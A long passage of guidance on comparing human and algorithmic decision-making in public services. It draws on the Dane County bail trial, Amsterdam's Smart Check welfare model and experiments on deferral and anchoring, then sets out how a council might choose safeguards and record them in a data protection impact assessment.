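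### Decisions whose right answer nobody learns

Experts can find out whether someone met the grant scheme's criteria even if the council refused them, because the facts about their income and rent exist either way. Other decisions depend on what people will do later. If a lender refuses someone or a judge jails them, nobody learns what they would have done otherwise. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it complicated the bail research by Kleinberg and colleagues.

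Suppose a lender's staff refused 400 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model would have approved 100 of those 400. The model is much better than the staff if all 100 would have repaid, and much worse if none would have. Testing it on the 600 people who received loans can't show how many of the 100 would have repaid.

A lender could test a model by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, although some of them would end up with debts they couldn't afford. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random for the same purpose, but it can randomise whether the judge sees the software's advice.

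### The Dane County bail trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge either requires a deposit (cash bail) or accepts a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond). The software, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

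Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* how county staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout of its advice only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else could see them in advance, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. The analysis covers 1,891 people's first cases. The judge received the PSA in 948 of them and not in the other 943.

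In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) count two kinds of error. The judge may give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, which the court can observe, or demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, which nobody can observe.

Random assignment gets around this problem. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to a larger share of those people in one group, the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on a smaller share of them. The trial can therefore measure the difference between the judge's error rates in the two groups, even though it can't measure either rate. The counts of new crimes in the earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues show how the calculation works.

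| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.38%) | 202 (21.31%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.39%) | 503 (53.06%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.24%) | 243 (25.63%) |

With the PSA, signature bonds that ended in a new crime fell by 1.07 percentage points. Signature bonds for people who did not commit a new crime rose by 0.67 points, so unnecessary cash bail fell by the same amount. Together, these changes lowered the judge's error rate by 1.74 points, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way, so the fall could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between the people arrested, and found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

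The advice changed some of the judge's decisions but didn't make them measurably more accurate. The decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in 75.5% when the judge could.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so that option is harder to assess. In 195 of the 943 cases without the printout, the PSA would have required cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, and the court knows how those people behaved. In another 89 cases (9.4%), the PSA would have given a signature bond but the judge required cash, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. If all 89 would have behaved well, the PSA was right and the judge wrong in every one of these cases, and if none would have, the reverse is true. The difference between the PSA's and the judge's error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range about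 19 percentage points wide.

Combining the groups narrows this range to about 15 points or less, because only 7.4% of cases had this kind of disagreement when the judge had seen the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues report the ends of the range, called bounds, instead of guessing at the missing outcomes.

The bounds were narrow enough for some conclusions. For all three outcomes, the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, and the difference was particularly large for non-white people. The paper's introduction states that the PSA's overall error rate was significantly worse than the judge's for two of the three outcomes, missed court dates and new violent crimes. If both kinds of error count equally, the detailed results support this only for new violent crimes. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counted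 at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better than the judge.

The same data can test any system that can process the old cases. The researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. It was also harsher than the judge and made more errors overall. Neither system had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest, which the judge had in every case, and this may be part of the reason the judge did better. The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA. That rule limited the advice to people with high scores on every risk, and it cut the error rate for new crimes by only about one point.

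These results conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, who found that an algorithm in another US city did better than most of the judges who overrode it. The courts and tools were different, so a council shouldn't assume that either result applies to its own decisions. The Dane County study tested one simple score in one county, and its analysis treats the decisions as those of a single judge. The findings come from a preprint that used only about 40% of the trial's cases and presents its numbers as an illustration of the method, with the final analysis still to come.

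### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam tested Smart Check silently, then on live cases. The city's caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

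People were still to make the final decisions. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, one employee would check each application the model flagged, another would investigate it and a third would decide.

For the silent test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Because the experts rechecked only flagged applications, they could measure how often a flag was wrong, but not how many faulty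 applications the model missed.

The city also examined its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Whether the model was biased depended partly on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for its first version:

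| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show non-Dutch applicants doing worse, but the last shows that a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. If the true share of faulty applications differs between two groups, a model generally can't give both groups equal results on all these measures. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

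To do this, it reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation counted for less, and Western ones for more. In new tests the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at almost the same rate, and in the city's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did an existing gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

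In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

The Pulitzer Center reports that during the live pilot a person reviewed the same applications as the model at the same time, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The register entry fits the second account better because it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them, when the labels could already have influenced the staff.

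Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. If it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, the gap would be 22%. A gap that large would appear almost one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months of testing.

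The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Applications went back to caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. A few weeks earlier, the city's executive had agreed in a letter to the local court of audit that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that stopping was itself a decision to return to a biased process.

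The city also let journalists check its work. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as probably the first arrangement of its kind. The arrangement depends on trust, because the journalists couldn't verify the totals and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its results. Even so, a council could offer a university or a claimants' group the same access.

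### Why a good test result can be wrong

Smart Check's results probably worsened partly because its training cases were unlike real ones. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. As in the earlier benefit fraud example, a larger share of a model's flags is wrong when the cases it is meant to find are rarer. Suppose a model flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 20% of those that don't. If half of all applications deserve investigation, 80% of its flags are right, but if only 7% do, 23% are right.

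An organisation can avoid this by testing on consecutive applications, including incomplete and unusual ones. It should also run the test long enough to cover seasonal changes, since a grant scheme may receive different kinds of application in January and July.

Caseworkers may behave differently because they know about the test. One may read every file closely for a fortnight and then go back to skimming, so the measured catch rate will be too high. She may also expect traps and overturn recommendations that were right, which raises the wrongful override rate. The council can tell staff that planted cases will appear in their ordinary work from time to time, without announcing when. It can also compare the time caseworkers spend on each file during the trial and in a normal month. If they average 12 minutes in the trial and five afterwards, the trial's rates don't apply to the service applicants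 will receive.

Treating past human decisions as the right answers can misstate the software's error rate. It is the most tempting shortcut because the organisation already has thousands of these decisions. In the silent run, it would have counted all 300 disagreements as mistakes by the software, and the 40 or so mistakes the software shared with caseworkers as correct. The software's error rate would have appeared to be 12% instead of 5%.

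## Choosing safeguards for each option

Once the council knows what mistakes its software and caseworkers make, it can choose safeguards aimed at those mistakes. UK law requires some safeguards for solely automated significant decisions, but an organisation can comply by providing a safeguard that few people use. Each safeguard also takes time, costs money or reduces privacy, and several can make decisions worse.

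### When the system decides alone

The software can decline to decide when it is uncertain and pass the case to a caseworker. This helps only if the software is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 expert players with 16 AI agents in a question-answering game. When a player and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted who was right little better than chance.

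The cut-off is also hard to set by instinct. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems that write an answer, score it and revise it over several rounds. Simple rules that released an answer after consistently high scores either broke a 5% limit on errors or released at most 1.30% of tasks without review. At 1.30%, the council would release only 130 of 10,000 grant applications without review, saving almost no staff time. Cho and Sun instead have experts judge a sample of outputs before launch and use the results to set the cut-off. The council could use the cases its experts settled in the silent run as that sample.

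A refused applicant needs reasons specific enough to dispute. "You did not meet our criteria" gives her nothing to answer, but if she is told "Our records show that you earned £1,900 in March, and the limit is £1,600", she can reply that the March figure included back pay. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft guidance, suggests that a refused borrower might need to know what data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation should also say whether another organisation's data influenced the decision.

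Reasons like these are easy to produce for fixed rules. For a complex model, developers often use a method such as LIME, which builds a simpler model to imitate the complex one for cases similar to the applicant's. The ICO warns that the simpler model does not represent the system's real logic and can mislead. If the letter gives an applicant's rent as the reason for refusal when her score depended mostly on irregular earnings, she may prove her rent and be refused again.

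She also needs an easy way to reach someone who can change the result. Reviewing refusals only on request takes much less staff time than reviewing them all. If a tenth of the scheme's 4,000 refused applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, staff would spend 200 hours a year on them, compared with 2,000 hours for reviewing every refusal. Staff would save that time by not reviewing the 3,600 people who don't ask, some of whom the software will have wrongly refused.

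Organisations must respond to requests within a month, and can take two more months for complex ones. That is too slow for someone who needs money for food, so the council should set its own shorter limit. The reviewer should also reach a view before reading the software's reasons, or the review may only confirm them.

Before taking something away from a person, an organisation can send them the proposed decision with reasons and wait for a reply. In the earlier fraud example, a model flagged 585 benefit claims, of which 495 were honest. If each claimant receives £100 a week, waiting four weeks would cost up to £36,000 in payments to the 90 fraudulent claimants, while stopping payments at once would withhold £198,000 from the honest ones over the same period.

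This safeguard is weak when people do not reply. Robodebt treated silence as agreement with the tax office's figure, and a longer deadline would not have fixed that. Cases without a reply should go to a caseworker, who can try to phone the person. Waiting also does not help someone refused a hardship grant, because she goes without money in the meantime. The council could pay her a small provisional sum instead.

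Finally, the council should name someone who can stop the system, agree in advance what would justify stopping it, and make sure that the manager responsible for the savings can't veto the decision. It also needs enough staff to process applications while the system is off. The scheme receives about 192 a week, so at half an hour each they would take 96 hours of staff time, or nearly three full-time caseworkers. Without those staff, stopping the system would mean making no decisions at all, so a manager who finds a fault may leave it running. The power to stop a system also does little if nobody is willing to use it, since both Michigan and Australia could have stopped theirs years earlier.

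### When a person decides

Reviewers help most when they have information the system lacks. The ICO gives the example of a system that counts a job applicant's years of experience while a person assesses how well the applicant writes. Such information also helped the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues. Collecting it takes time and reduces privacy, so the council should ask only for information that would change a decision. If most of its software's errors involve irregular earnings, caseworkers could request one employer's letter and no bank statements. Irrelevant details, such as an accent heard on the telephone, can also mislead caseworkers.

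To prevent anchoring, the caseworker can record a decision before seeing the software's. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses this mathematically for a system that shortlists options and a person who picks one. The pair can choose better than either would alone, even when both are equally accurate, if the person ranks the options independently. If the system's ranking influences the person's, the pair does worse. A recruiter should therefore receive a shortlist in random order.

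However, people who form a view before seeing an AI's advice can be reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The paper used over 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than advice on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

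| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who received AI advice | Second person who judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases | Agreed with the AI in 71% |
| AI was wrong | Kept the right answer in 80% of cases | Rejected the AI's answer in 47% |

The second person accepted more of the AI's right answers but also more of its wrong ones. This helped overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining old decisions, so they did not observe staff working this way.

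The same exchange could be a bad one for the grant scheme. In the silent run, the software and the caseworkers disagreed on 300 of 2,500 applications. If a second caseworker settled these at the success rates in the table, about 147 errors would remain, compared with 125 for the software alone. If the second caseworker were right in 80% of both kinds of disagreement, the total would be about 100. The council should therefore give this job to its best staff, as Berger and colleagues also suggest.

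A limit on caseload protects the time a reviewer needs. At half an hour each, a caseworker can review 12 refusals in a six-hour day. The limit fails if applications keep arriving faster than staff can handle them and the council has no rule for the surplus, because staff will either let a queue grow or quietly speed up. The council could decide in advance that caseworkers review the cases with the highest expected harm and that the others go out as solely automated decisions, with the safeguards those require. Time alone doesn't guarantee attention. Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per denial was plainly too little, but the council can't infer from that figure whether 20 minutes is better than 10.

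Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. The ICO expects them to be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding it, and says that policies and training can't create this confidence without a supportive culture. Organisations can also ask caseworkers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing doesn't save them paperwork. At two minutes for each of 4,000 refusals, this would take 133 hours a year. The requirement fails if caseworkers paste the same sentence every time. Too much protection can also encourage needless overrides.

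Training works best when it covers the specific ways the system fails. A caseworker who knows that the software misreads seasonal earnings can check for that error, whereas a general warning may only make her more suspicious. The ICO suggests testing whether reviewers can predict how the output would change with different inputs. A trainer might ask what the software would do if a fisherman were paid monthly instead of twice a year. The council must retrain caseworkers whenever the supplier updates the software, or they will be looking for faults that no longer exist.

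Feedback on outcomes may also help, although the experiments described earlier leave this uncertain. The council can provide it by showing caseworkers the experts' answers to some of the cases they have decided. Appeals are a poor substitute because a caseworker who hears only about successful ones learns of her wrongful refusals but not her wrongful awards, so she may become too generous without becoming more accurate.

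### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation can automate most decisions and refer only the severe or uncertain cases to human reviewers. In the grant scheme, reviewing only refusals gave a lower severity score than full automation or full review. Selecting cases by uncertainty needs a further check because it depends on the software's confidence score.

The silent run can provide it. The council sorts the 2,500 applications by confidence and looks at the 500 lowest. Suppose they contain 75 of the software's 125 errors. At the rates used earlier, caseworkers would catch about 23 of these and introduce about nine. If the 500 contained only 25 errors, a fifth of the total, choosing cases by confidence score would be no better than choosing them at random. Caseworkers would catch about eight errors and introduce about ten.

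This calculation assumes that caseworkers treat a referred case like any other, which may be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with breathing failure. For the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Other clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them on those conditions, but their accuracy recovered only partly, and they left significantly more patients without treatment they needed.

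The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so a real system would hide incorrect predictions less reliably. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. A caseworker could similarly treat "the software could not decide" as a reason to refuse. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an experiment with conservation data, found that what people are told about a system's decision to defer significantly changes their accuracy. The council should therefore test the exact wording its caseworkers will see.

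### How routing by uncertainty can disadvantage some groups

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse what happens when a system is more uncertain about some groups than others. They measure uncertainty with entropy. If p is the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower will repay, then:

Entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the model's estimated probability is 50% and falls to 0 when the estimate is 0% or 100%. If a lender treats anything above 0.72 as uncertain, it will refer every applicant with an estimate between about 20% and 80% to a human reviewer.

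Applying the same threshold to everyone can affect some groups more than others. Models have less data on people with short or patchy credit histories, so their estimates for these applicants tend to fall in the middle. Suppose the lender refers 10% of 9,000 applicants with ordinary histories to an officer and 50% of 1,000 with patchy ones. Applicants with patchy histories make up 10% of all applicants but 36% of those referred. They wait longer, and their results depend more on which officer they get. Some of the uncertainty may also come from a fault in the model, because its estimates can be right on average across all applicants and still be wrong for one group.

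Referral can still help the group, as it helped people with irregular earnings in the grant scheme. But Sargeant and colleagues argue that being put through a different process can itself be a legal disadvantage. If the group shares a characteristic such as ethnicity, the threshold could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 unless the lender can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A council also has a duty to check for discrimination. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal found, without requiring proof of bias, that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased.

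Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling an uncertain prediction. The system can withhold it and leave the reviewer to decide unaided, or show it with a yellow flag that makes the reviewer slow down. They consider the flag legally safer, because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still sees whatever information the prediction contains.

A hurried officer may ignore the flag or read it as a warning about the applicant. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that an officer will see the flag and refuse a loan the model tentatively favoured. If officers do this more often to one ethnic group, the flag harms the people it was meant to protect. Their evidence that most overrides don't help comes from Angelova's study, which looked at bail judges rather than lenders. They also describe a Wisconsin ruling that required five written warnings with a risk score used in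 sentencing, and they doubt that the warnings made judges more sceptical.

*Unequal Uncertainty* concludes that flags are preferable, but it is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases, and its conclusion is about lawfulness, not accuracy. Jabbour's experiment tested withholding but not flags. An organisation choosing between the two would have to try both on its own reviewers and compare the results by group. It can reduce the problem beforehand by correcting the model's estimates for groups where they are inaccurate.

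### Advice designed for the person who receives it

Most systems recommend the decision they would make alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested advice designed around what the person already knows. In an online experiment, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants saw only the job (engineering, sales or communications), while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type (A to E). Either piece of information alone, used perfectly, would give the right answer 76% of the time.

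Participants knew that all the engineers were good, so they needed no help assessing them. The ordinary algorithm took engineers into account anyway. It recommended hiring type E applicants because most of them were good overall, although most of those in sales and communications were bad. The complementary algorithm left out the engineers and recommended against hiring type E applicants. Other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

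| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, withheld for some types | 80.1% |

People given complementary advice did better than they did alone and better than the best algorithm could have done alone. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The advice relies on people ignoring it when they know better. A participant who always followed it would have rejected good engineers and done worse than with the ordinary advice. This makes it risky for an office whose reviewers tend to accept the advice they are shown. The advice also depends on people understanding the algorithm. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and among them the differences between the types of advice were mostly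 too uncertain to interpret.

The researchers also knew exactly what each participant knew, but a council would not know this about its caseworkers. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a method for organisations that have only past decisions and the right answers. The system recommends the opposite of the usual staff decision where that decision has been wrong often enough, and otherwise makes no recommendation. If a wrongful refusal is five times as harmful as a wrongful award, the system would recommend an award where more than one in six of the caseworkers' refusals of similar applicants had been wrong. The rule assumes that caseworkers are at least as likely to take the advice when they are mistaken as when they are right.

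No direct replication seems to have appeared, but two experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with recommendations from a personal AI and a company's system. When the researchers adjusted the company's advice to offset the personal AI's error, people's average forecast error fell from 30.3 to 24.9. The adjustment used the correct answers, which a real adviser would not have. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) found that people recovered more of the answers they had missed when the researchers set the AI a stricter target for supplying them.

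### Matching each risk to a safeguard

The evidence is strongest for changes to how people and systems combine their judgements, because researchers can test these changes in experiments. Safeguards that help people after a decision are harder to test, and the support for them comes mostly from guidance and from cases where the safeguards were missing.

| Risk | Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Strength |
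|---|---|---|---|
| System decides cases it is likely to get wrong | Decline to decide, with a cut-off set from checked cases | Cho and Sun kept errors within a limit; in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, deferring recovered only part of the lost accuracy | Mixed |
| People can't tell what to contest | Reasons specific to the case | ICO guidance, which reports no test | Little |
| Wrongful automatic refusals | Easy human review on request | Many appeals succeed, but few people appeal | Some |
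| Harm that can't be undone | Hold severe decisions | Michigan and Robodebt show the harm of acting first; neither tested waiting | Little |
| One fault affects everyone | Power to stop, with staff to take over | ICO guidance, which reports no test | Little |
| Reviewer knows no more than the system | Extra information | Improved radiologists' performance | Some |
| Reviewer anchors on the output | Separate judgements, with a second person for disagreements | Better than advice in ten datasets, but recalculated from old decisions | Some |
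| Rushed review | Caseload limit | Cigna shows the danger, not the right limit | Little |
| Fear of blame | Protection for overrides, and reasons for agreeing too | Polish staff cited fear of repercussions; nobody there tested a remedy | Little |
| Reviewer misunderstands the system | Training on known failures | Advice helped more clearly in McLaughlin and Spiess' experiment among people who understood it | Little |
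| Reviewer never learns the right answer | Outcome feedback | A positive but uncertain association across experiments | Little |
| Advice repeats what the reviewer knows | Complementary advice | One randomised online experiment with invented applicants | Some |
| Uncertain cases fall mostly on one group | Compare referral rates and correct the model's estimates | Legal analysis by Sargeant and colleagues, without a trial | Little |

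## Recording the comparison in an impact assessment and keeping it up to date

The council now has a preferred option, measured error rates and a list of safeguards. UK law requires it to record much of this in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the scheme starts.

### When the law requires a DPIA

Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing. Article 35(3)(a) always requires one when an organisation bases significant decisions on a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means.

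The word "solely" does not appear in that provision. A caseworker who sees the software's score when deciding a grant still bases her decision on its evaluation, so all three of the council's options need a DPIA. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, which predates the 2025 Act, states that the duty can apply when processing isn't solely automated. The ICO's 2026 draft, *What else do we need to consider?*, keeps that position for significant decisions based on profiling. An organisation that adds a reviewer to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions therefore still has to write the assessment.

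Large-scale use of health data or criminal records also requires a DPIA, and the ICO lists ten more types of processing that do. According to the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, an organisation only has to check at this stage for features that point to a potential high risk. It assesses the actual risk in the DPIA itself. In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, the ICO expects the vast majority of AI uses to need a DPIA and wants organisations that decide otherwise to document why.

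Article 35(7) sets four minimum contents:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures that will address those risks

The council must also take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate ask applicants or their representatives for their views. The ICO says a DPIA for AI should also state how much human involvement there is and at what stage. It should show that the organisation considered less risky alternatives and explain why it didn't choose them. If AI will complement or replace human decisions, the DPIA should also document how the project might compare human and algorithmic accuracy side by side. The council can take that comparison from its silent run.

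The council has to finish its DPIA before it processes anyone's data, but it can only measure error rates by processing data. It can deal with this by writing two versions. The first covers the silent run, contains estimates and explains how the council will test them. The second replaces the estimates with measurements before the software affects any applicant.

### When to consult the regulator

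Article 36 requires an organisation to consult the ICO before processing personal data if its DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to mitigate it. The ICO and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* both interpret this as the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, although the literal wording would cover every high-risk project, however good its safeguards.

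The ICO has eight weeks to give written advice and can take up to 14 in complex cases. This period pauses while it waits for missing information. It may let the project proceed, suggest further safeguards, issue a warning, or limit or ban the processing. A council that planned to open a winter hardship scheme in November would need to apply by the end of July to be safe.

### What belongs in the risk management policy

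A DPIA covers one system, or a set of similar ones. A risk management policy applies to all of an organisation's systems and sets the rules for judging each DPIA. The policy states how much risk to individuals the organisation will accept (its risk appetite). The ICO considers zero tolerance of risk unrealistic, and the law doesn't require it.

The policy should also set out who approves and who checks a system. The ICO asks for an independent approval process for each use of AI, and for named people responsible for testing and final validation. Those people should be accountable if the system makes human reviews less effective, and should sign it off only if it meets the policy. The ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI* also calls for a corporate risk register (a list of risks that senior managers track) and evidence that those managers have seen and accepted the risks. Staff also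 need to know who to tell when something goes wrong, and how quickly that person must act.

Suppose the council's policy uses the same scales as a DPIA form from Warwickshire County Council, which rates likelihood as remote, possible or probable, and severity as minimal, significant or severe. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* explains that high risk can come from a high probability of some harm or a lower possibility of serious harm. The council combines the scales like this:

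| | Minimal harm | Significant harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Probable | Medium | High | High |

Likelihood ratings such as "remote" and "probable" need definitions. The council's policy calls a harm remote if it affects fewer than 4% of the people exposed to it, probable if it affects more than 20%, and possible in between. For a fault that would affect many people at once, it applies the same percentages to the chance of the fault occurring in a year. It counts wrongful refusals even if they are later overturned, because an appeal comes too late to prevent the harm. A service manager may accept a low risk and a director a medium one. Nobody may accept a high risk without consulting the ICO.

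These rules have to be in the policy, and the council has to adopt them before testing, because a project team that wrote its own rules could choose a definition of "remote" that suited its results.

### Recording options that are still open

The ICO wants an organisation to record "the risk and controls for each option" throughout the system's life if it hasn't settled on an option, or if it prefers full automation even though that may carry more risk to individuals.

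Recording each option separately matters most when an organisation already prefers automation. A manager who wants to save staff time may describe automation as the plan and mention human review in a single sentence. If the assessment sets out the risks, controls and evidence for each option, a senior manager can see what applicants would lose in exchange for the saving.

The ICO doesn't prescribe a layout. The council uses seven stages: design, data and training, testing, launch, operation, change and retirement. At each stage it records the main risk of each option, how likely and severe the harm is, what will control it, who is responsible, what evidence the council holds, and what risk remains. The entries here are invented, and a real record would have several risks in each box.

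| Stage and option | Risk to applicants | Likelihood and severity | Control | Owner | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: automation | Refused people can't tell what to dispute | Probable, significant: high | Specific reasons and a contact link | Service manager | Letters tested on applicants | Medium |
| Design: full review | Caseworkers see only the software's data and can't add anything | Probable, significant: high | Access to further evidence; authority to change any result | Head of casework | Screen trial with caseworkers | Medium |
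| Design: refusals only | Letters don't show whether a person or the software decided | Probable, minimal: medium | Separate letters for awards and refusals | Data protection officer | Letters tested on applicants | Low |
| Data: all three | Few irregular earners in the training data; 20% of their results are wrong | Possible, severe: high | More of their cases in training, then a new test | Data scientist | Error rate by group | High |
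| Data: full review | Staff open all 10,000 files | Probable, significant: high | Employer's letter instead of bank statements; access log | Data protection officer | Count of documents opened | Medium |
| Data: refusals only | Staff open 4,000 files | Probable, significant: high | The same | Data protection officer | Count of documents opened | Medium |
| Testing: automation | The software may be wrong in 7% of cases, not 5% | Possible, severe: high | Experts check more cases where software and staff agreed | Independent validator | Silent-run report | Medium |
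| Testing: full review | Caseworkers are more careful in the trial than afterwards | Probable, significant: high | Planted errors in ordinary work | Independent validator | Time per case, during and after the trial | Medium |
| Testing: refusals only | Reviewers miss most wrongful refusals of irregular earners | Possible, severe: high | Employer's letter covering the whole year | Independent validator | Trial with extra planted errors for this group | High until the trial succeeds |

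The remaining stages begin when the software starts to affect people.

| Stage and option | Risk to applicants | Likelihood and severity | Control | Owner | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch: automation | A fault reaches everyone on the first day | Possible, severe: high | Start in one district | Service manager | Recheck of the first month's decisions | Medium |
| Launch: full review | A queue forms, as reviews need 96 staff hours a week | Probable, severe: high | Three caseworkers and a rule for surplus cases | Head of casework | Weekly count of people waiting | Medium |
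| Launch: refusals only | A queue forms, as reviews need 38 staff hours a week | Possible, severe: high | Two caseworkers, so that one can be away | Head of casework | Weekly count of people waiting | Medium |
| Operation: automation | The software wrongly refuses 300 people a year | Possible, severe: high | Review on request | Appeals manager | Requests made and granted | High: 300 refused (4.9% of entitled people) |
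| Operation: full review | The same | Possible, severe: high | Caseworker checks every case | Head of casework | Planted errors caught | High: 326 refused (5.3%) |
| Operation: refusals only | The same | Possible, severe: high | Caseworker checks every refusal | Head of casework | Planted errors caught | Medium: 210 refused (3.4%) |
| Change: automation | An update wrongly refuses another 2,000 people a year | Possible, severe: high | Old cases rerun before each update; weekly count of refusals | Data scientist | Change log | Medium |
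| Change: full review | Caseworkers look for faults that the update removed | Probable, significant: high | Retraining before release | Head of casework | Planted errors caught | Medium |
| Change: refusals only | An update moves errors into awards, which nobody reviews | Possible, minimal: low | Check of 50 awards a month | Independent validator | Results of the checks | Low |
| Retirement: automation | Nobody left at the council can assess a claim | Possible, severe: high | Staff decide some applications themselves each month | Head of casework | Results of those cases | Medium |
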